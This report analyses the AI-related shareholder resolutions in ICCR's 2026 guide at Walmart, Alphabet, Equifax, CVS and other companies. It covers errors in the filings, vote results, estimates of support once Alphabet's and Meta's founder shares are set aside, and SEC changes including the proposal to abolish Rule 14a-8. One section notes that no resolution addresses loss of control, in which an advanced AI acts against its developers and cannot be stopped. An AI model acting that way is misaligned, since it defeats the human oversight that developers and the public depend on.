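The most obvious error is in the Walmart resolution, which says that the company's chief technology officer highlighted "an estimated $815 billion AI investment". United for Respect Education Fund repeats the figure in its letter and cites the same article in CIO, a trade magazine. Later in the letter, it calculates from Walmart's accounts that the company invested $16.5 billion in AI, automation and other advanced technology in its 2026 financial year, about 2.3 percent of revenue. Those two numbers imply revenue of roughly $717 billion, so the supposed AI investment is larger than Walmart's revenue for the year and about 49 times the $16.5 billion.

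Someone may have mistaken Walmart's stock-market value, which was close to $815 billion in the autumn of 2025, for its AI budget. The argument still holds without the error, because the group calculates that technology spending has nearly tripled in five years, which is enough to justify asking about the effect on workers. But the error hurts the filers' credibility, since anyone who knows the company's size will doubt their other figures.

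In its resolution at Salesforce, NorthStar says that companies without adequate AI safeguards face legal and reputational risks. Its footnote leads to an article about Colombian victims who won a lawsuit against the banana company Chiquita, which has nothing to do with AI. But NorthStar also cites a 2023 federal settlement over discriminatory hiring software, so the resolution doesn't depend on the Chiquita case.

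NorthStar's claim that AI resolutions "more than quadrupled" from 2023 to 2024 probably exaggerates the trend, since the PRI and the Harvard Forum review found much less growth. NorthStar's argument needs only the milder point that shareholders are paying more attention to AI, which is better supported. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) found that AI resolutions at Amazon, Meta and Alphabet reached double figures for the first time in 2026.

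At CVS, Open MIC and two Catholic investors want the Audit Committee's charter to cover cybersecurity risks from AI and its members to have enough expertise. They say that CVS is deploying AI "personal health agents" that can analyze lab results, insurance claims and data from wearable devices, but the footnote for this claim is blank. The claim is their most specific evidence of what an attacker could reach. The case for changing the charter relies instead on the existing charter, which the filers say never mentions AI, and on directors' published biographies, both of which investors can check.

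The Equifax resolution has a less obvious wrong link. The filers quote an Equifax executive who, they say, wrote on the company's website that some risks of AI agents are "not part of existing control frameworks", but their footnote links to an Irish law firm's website. The quotation is the closest the resolution comes to an admission by the company, so it is worth finding the original before relying on it.

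### Risks the resolutions leave out

The resolutions mostly cover risks that already cause complaints or lawsuits, such as surveillance, discrimination, false information and lost jobs. None of the ten tagged resolutions or the three on military technology addresses loss of control, in which an advanced AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. They also don't mention the risk of someone using AI to help make a biological weapon or carry out another attack that kills very large numbers of people.

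A few passages come close to raising catastrophic risks from AI. The Equifax filers quote a privacy lawyer's warning that AI agents may act "in ways that conflict with human interests and values", but they apply it to data protection. In the resolution on Salesforce's military AI, Open MIC warns that fast machine decisions could make a conflict more likely to escalate, then asks for a yearly summary of the company's projects. Vancity uses the phrase "existential threat" to describe the threat that generative AI's falsehoods pose to the technology itself. SHARE's proposed charter for Alphabet is broad enough to include catastrophic risks, although SHARE doesn't mention them.

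The format of a resolution may explain part of this gap. Filers have 500 words to convince other investors that a risk could cost this particular company money, which is easier to do with past fines and lawsuits than with an event that has never happened. A catastrophe would also harm society, and therefore every company an investor owns. ICCR already makes that argument about climate change, which it calls "a profound systemic risk to society, the economy and their portfolios", but none of these filers applies it to a catastrophe involving advanced AI.

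## What happened to the AI resolutions after publication

At least five of the ten resolutions that ICCR tagged as AI in 2026 went to a vote, and shareholders rejected all five. The Equifax filers withdrew their resolution after reaching an agreement, and the Amazon resolution never went to a vote.

| Company | Subject | Status in the guide | Outcome | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Effects of immigration policy | Filed | Rejected | 1.8% |
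| Amazon | Whether AI sales match its principles | Challenged | No vote | No vote |
| Palantir | Human rights impact of its products | Challenged | — | — |
| Walmart | Effects of AI and automation on workers | Filed | Rejected | — |
| Salesforce | AI and human rights commitments | Filed | — | — |
| Alphabet | Board oversight of AI | Filed | Rejected | 3.7% |
| Alphabet | False information from generative AI | Filed | Rejected | 9.3% |
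| Equifax | AI agents | Agreement | Withdrawn | No vote |
| CVS Health | Cybersecurity risks from AI | Filed | Probably withdrawn | No vote |
| Meta | Data from chatbot conversations | Filed | Rejected | — |

(Dashes mark missing information.)

The Alphabet percentages come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a data vendor's analysis that takes its totals from the company's official filing. Meta's shareholders voted on 27 May, according to Webull's *Meta Shareholders Reject Proposal On Dual Class Capital Structure* (2026). Alphabet's shareholders voted on 5 June.

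### Agreements and exclusions

ICCR doesn't print the terms of Equifax's agreement, and PRI's *Agentic AI at EQUIFAX INC* lists the resolution only as withdrawn. Open MIC's *Equifax* says the withdrawal came "on the basis of those representations", which suggests the filers relied on statements by the company. Those statements could be anything from a promise to publish a report to a private account of controls Equifax already had. The best way to judge the agreement is by whether Equifax publishes anything new about its AI agents.

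The CVS filers probably withdrew their resolution too. Open MIC refers to withdrawn "proposals" in the plural, and its *Cybersecurity and Privacy* discusses the Equifax and CVS resolutions together. Glass Lewis also found only two 2026 votes on AI at companies outside the technology sector and closely related businesses, and those were at Walmart and the utility Southern Company, not CVS.

Amazon told the SEC that it would exclude seven resolutions, and none of the seven went to a vote. The AI resolution was presumably one of them, since the guide lists it as challenged along with three others that ICCR members filed at Amazon.

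*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits the oversight resolution with some success before the vote, because Alphabet created its Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. The resolution is unlikely to have led to the committee, because SHARE filed it in response to the reorganization that included the committee.

### Votes on data centers

The three resolutions on climate promises and data centers, at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, have no AI tag. The Amazon resolution received 18.4 percent of the vote, down from 20.1 percent in 2025 but still more than any AI-tagged resolution with a known result. The Alphabet resolution received 7.4 percent and the Meta resolution 6.9 percent.

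Most of the gap between Amazon and the other two companies probably comes from who holds the votes at those two, so Amazon's shareholders may not care more than twice as much about the subject.

### How to read a vote

Most resolutions are advisory, so even a majority wouldn't force a company to act. A vote matters mainly as a signal to the board and other investors. Open MIC's *Google's AI Misinformation Risk* says that many boards and institutional investors treat support above 20 percent as a reason to open talks. Open MIC supported one of the Alphabet resolutions and has an interest in a low threshold, although ICCR's own standard for a very successful vote is not much higher, at 25 percent.

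Dual-class shares make this signal harder to interpret. Alphabet's Class A shares have one vote each, Class B shares have ten, and Class C shares, which make up 45 percent of the total, have none. Insiders hold almost all the Class B shares, which carry 58.9 percent of the votes but make up 6.9 percent of all shares. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control just over half of all votes. Meta's founder controls 60.8 percent of the votes there.

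Alphabet doesn't publish results by class, but anyone can estimate them. For the resolution on false information from generative AI, the calculation goes like this:

1. Shareholders cast about 12,370 million votes, counting abstentions. About 1,146 million were in favor, which gives the official 9.3 percent.
2. Class B had 835.8 million shares with ten votes each, or about 8,358 million votes.
3. Assume that every Class B share voted, and voted against. Subtracting those votes leaves about 4,013 million from Class A.
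4. All 1,146 million votes in favor then came from Class A, so support there was 1,146 / 4,013, or 28.6 percent.

Open MIC gives 28.9 percent for the same vote. It almost certainly excluded abstentions, since the result without them is exactly that figure.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* describes this method as conservative, but it gives the highest possible estimate of outside support. The estimate would be lower if any Class B shares had voted in favor, because fewer of the votes in favor would have come from Class A. It would also be lower if any Class B shares had not voted, because more of the total votes would have come from Class A. Directors and executives hold 92.2 percent of Class B. If none of the other 7.8 percent had voted, the estimate would fall to about 24.6 percent, still well above the official result.

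The same method gives these estimates for other Alphabet resolutions:

| Resolution | Official result | Estimate without Class B |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Use of data in AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| False information from generative AI | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Climate commitments and data centers | 7.3% | 22.6% |
| Board oversight of AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Effects of immigration policy | 1.8% | 5.6% |

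(The official data-center result is 7.3 percent with abstentions and 7.4 percent without.)

By this estimate, Alphabet's outside shareholders supported the data-center resolution slightly more than Amazon's shareholders did. A rougher calculation for Meta gives a similar result. If all shareholders voted and the founder opposed the resolution, the 6.9 percent in favor came from the remaining 39.2 percent of votes, so support among other holders was about 18 percent. It would be higher if some of them didn't vote.

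Founders' votes don't explain every poor result. Even excluding Class B shares, the resolution on board oversight of AI received only 11.5 percent, less than half the figure for the resolution on false information. Glass Lewis suggests that investors hesitate to overrule a board on how it divides its work unless the filer identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution. It adds that some may worry about overloading audit committees. Both points are relevant to SHARE's choice of the Audit Committee.

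The most popular AI resolution at Alphabet came from outside ICCR. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked for a report on improper use of data in AI and received an estimated 37.6 percent of the Class A vote. Concern about how companies obtain training data evidently extends well beyond investors who share ICCR's politics.

Two ICCR members, NorthStar and Mercy Investment Services, filed the resolution that would give every Alphabet share one vote. Outside shareholders supported it almost unanimously, but it can't pass unless the founders vote to give up control. A similar resolution at Meta received 26.5 percent of the vote. Glass Lewis calculates that a majority of independent shareholders supported the resolutions at both companies.

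Founders' votes also affect which resolutions can come back, because Rule 14a-8's minimums for refiling apply to the official result. Alphabet could refuse a similar oversight resolution for three years because this one received 3.7 percent, below the first-year minimum of 5 percent, although 11.5 percent would have cleared it. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats the data-center resolution as eligible to return in 2027, but Alphabet could refuse that one too, because it received 8.2 percent in 2025 and 7.3 percent in 2026, and the minimum after two votes is 15 percent. Amazon's version cleared that minimum, but would need 25 percent in a third vote to be eligible again.

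Later events can also change how a result looks. In early June, a regional court in Munich temporarily barred Google from spreading false claims about two publishers in the AI summaries above its search results. Open MIC reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because they contained claims that none of the linked pages made. Google said that the overwhelming majority of its summaries are accurate and that it was reviewing the decision, which was not final. The ruling supports the filers' warning about legal risk better than some of the lawsuits in the resolution do.

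### Average support since 2024

Average support for AI resolutions has fallen since 2024. One series puts it at 22.6 percent that year and 14.7 percent in 2025. Two others continue into 2026:

| Series | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass Lewis: Alphabet, Amazon and Meta | 21.4% | 9.8% | 7.6% |
| ISS STOXX: US companies, to the end of June | — | 10.4% | 7.8% |

ISS STOXX's *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (Mishra, 2026) counted 18 AI resolutions filed by 30 June 2026, of which 13 reached a ballot. ISS STOXX, which employs Mishra, sells governance research and voting advice. The sources' figures for 2025 differ by several points, so a 2026 figure from one shouldn't be compared with a 2024 figure from another.

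The fall between 2025 and 2026 probably reflects little change in investors' opinions, because resolutions filed in both years received almost the same support each year. Support for the National Legal and Policy Center's resolution went from 12.4 to 12.3 percent at Alphabet and from 9.9 to 10.2 percent at Meta. Support for the data-center resolutions fell by less than two percentage points at Amazon and less than one at Alphabet.

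A change in the mix of resolutions explains more. A 2026 resolution asking Amazon to set up a worker-oriented AI advisory council received 0.001 percent support. Support that low suggests that most shareholders never had the resolution on their ballots, perhaps because someone raised it at the meeting itself. If Glass Lewis averaged ten resolutions, leaving this one out would raise the 2026 average from 7.6 to about 8.4 percent.

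Alphabet, Amazon and Meta also account for the great majority of votes on AI resolutions at all companies, so even a market-wide average depends heavily on Alphabet and Meta, where founders can outvote everyone else. It depends on them even more when Amazon keeps a resolution off its ballot.

The larger fall, from 2024 to 2025, is harder to dismiss. Support for all environmental and social resolutions also dropped then, from 15.5 to 10.6 percent in Mishra's figures. It slipped again to 9.7 percent in 2026, but only because the total includes resolutions from opponents of such policies, which averaged about 1.6 percent. Without them, support rose from 14.3 to 15.2 percent. AI resolutions therefore did worse in 2026 than resolutions on the causes ICCR members usually promote, at least before any adjustment for founders' votes.

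### ICCR's results in 2025

ICCR's *Catalyzing Corporate Change* (2025), its recap of that season, covers 347 resolutions on all subjects:

| Outcome | Resolutions |
|---|---|
| Went to a vote | 148 |
| Left out by the company | 85 |
| Withdrawn for agreement | 66 |
| Withdrawn for other reasons | 34 |
| Awaiting a result | 14 |

The resolutions that went to a vote averaged 19.5 percent support, and thirteen won majorities, up from four the year before. ICCR gives no separate result for AI resolutions. It lists data-protection assessments and climate plans for data centers among the season's new subjects, but none of the agreements it describes is about AI.

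The 19.5 percent is a poor comparison for the AI votes because it includes corporate governance, the largest category that year, and some governance requests are very popular. In 2026, resolutions to elect the whole board every year averaged 82.7 percent support across the market, according to Mishra.

Agreements made up 19 percent of the 2025 total, down from just over 31 percent in 2023. Companies challenged 47 percent of members' resolutions, up from 17 percent in 2024, and kept 24 percent of all filings off the ballot.

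### A narrower route to the ballot

ICCR blames the rise in challenges on Staff Legal Bulletin 14M, which the SEC's staff issued midway through the 2025 season. The bulletin withdrew earlier guidance and made it easier for companies to leave out environmental and social resolutions. The staff also gave companies extra time to use it, so filers who had written their resolutions under the old guidance had to defend them under the new guidance.

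On 17 November 2025, SEC staff announced that they would stop answering most no-action requests for the coming season. Companies could then decide for themselves whether SEC rules allowed them to exclude a resolution, at the risk of a lawsuit. By the time the 2026 guide came out, companies had told ICCR members they intended to exclude 84 resolutions, about a fifth of the total.

The effect was clearest at Amazon. In 2025, the company tried to exclude twelve resolutions. The staff agreed to exclude five, filers withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026, without the staff's review, all seven resolutions Amazon tried to exclude stayed off the ballot. The staff might have agreed to exclude some of them under the old system, but nobody outside the company had to approve the decision.

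Across the market, companies excluded 111 of 482 environmental and social resolutions in the first half of 2025 and 59 of 275 a year later, according to Mishra's figures, so the rate fell slightly, from 23 to 21 percent. However, the number filed fell by 43 percent, and filers may have dropped the resolutions they expected companies to exclude. Mishra suggests that the change pushed some investors into private negotiations. But he also thinks companies have become less willing to bargain because they expect low votes, which would give investors less leverage as they come to rely more on negotiation.

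Some filers have gone to court. In February 2026, four New York City pension funds sued AT&T for excluding a resolution on workforce diversity, and the company quickly agreed to put it to a vote. The Nathan Cummings Foundation, one of the Equifax filers, sued the weapons and police-technology company Axon over a resolution on political spending. The AT&T case shows that a lawsuit can work, but a congregation with a few thousand dollars in shares is much less likely than a large pension fund to bring one.

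Small holders have also lost a way to reach other shareholders. In late January 2026, SEC staff said they would object if anyone holding less than $5 million of a company's shares posted a notice of exempt solicitation on EDGAR, the SEC's public filing system. SHARE's letter on Alphabet was one such notice. ICCR says the change will stop "the vast majority of shareholders" from posting these notices on EDGAR. They can still publish their arguments elsewhere, but investors who look for voting information on EDGAR won't find them.

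### The proposal to end Rule 14a-8

In October 2025, SEC chair Paul Atkins questioned the legal basis for most resolutions. By ICCR's account, he suggested that nonbinding resolutions might be improper under the law of Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated. If they were, companies could exclude nearly all of them. ICCR sent him a rebuttal arguing that this reading would dismantle more than 80 years of investor rights.

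In September 2026, the SEC went further and proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8 altogether. *ICCR Responds to the SEC's Proposal to Rescind Rule 14a-8* (Wokaty, 2026) reports the response of Zinner, ICCR's chief executive, who called the plan "an attack on the fundamental rights of shareholders". He said that talks between investors and companies had produced many policies that are now standard practice, and he accused the SEC of repeating "tired attacks" on filers and the subjects of their proposals. The comment period closed in November, and the proposal was still pending in early December.

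Zinner's argument about talks is harder to check than a vote result, because companies rarely say why they change a policy. The closest example among the AI resolutions is Equifax's agreement, which came while the company faced a possible vote. Without the rule, Equifax could have refused the request and also refused to hold a vote on it.

If the SEC rescinds the rule, federal law will no longer require US companies to print shareholders' resolutions. All ten AI-tagged resolutions in the 2026 guide are at US companies, and so are the ten untagged ones whose arguments refer to AI. Some companies might still print a resolution voluntarily, or because state law or their own bylaws required it. Filers could also pay to send shareholders their own proxy materials.

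Without Rule 14a-8, a future guide could still list resolutions at foreign companies the rule doesn't cover, such as the one on health data at Loblaw. ICCR could also publish members' requests to US companies, any agreements that follow, and campaigns to vote against particular directors. Shareholders would still elect directors, but at Alphabet and Meta the founders' shares would outweigh everyone else's in those votes too.
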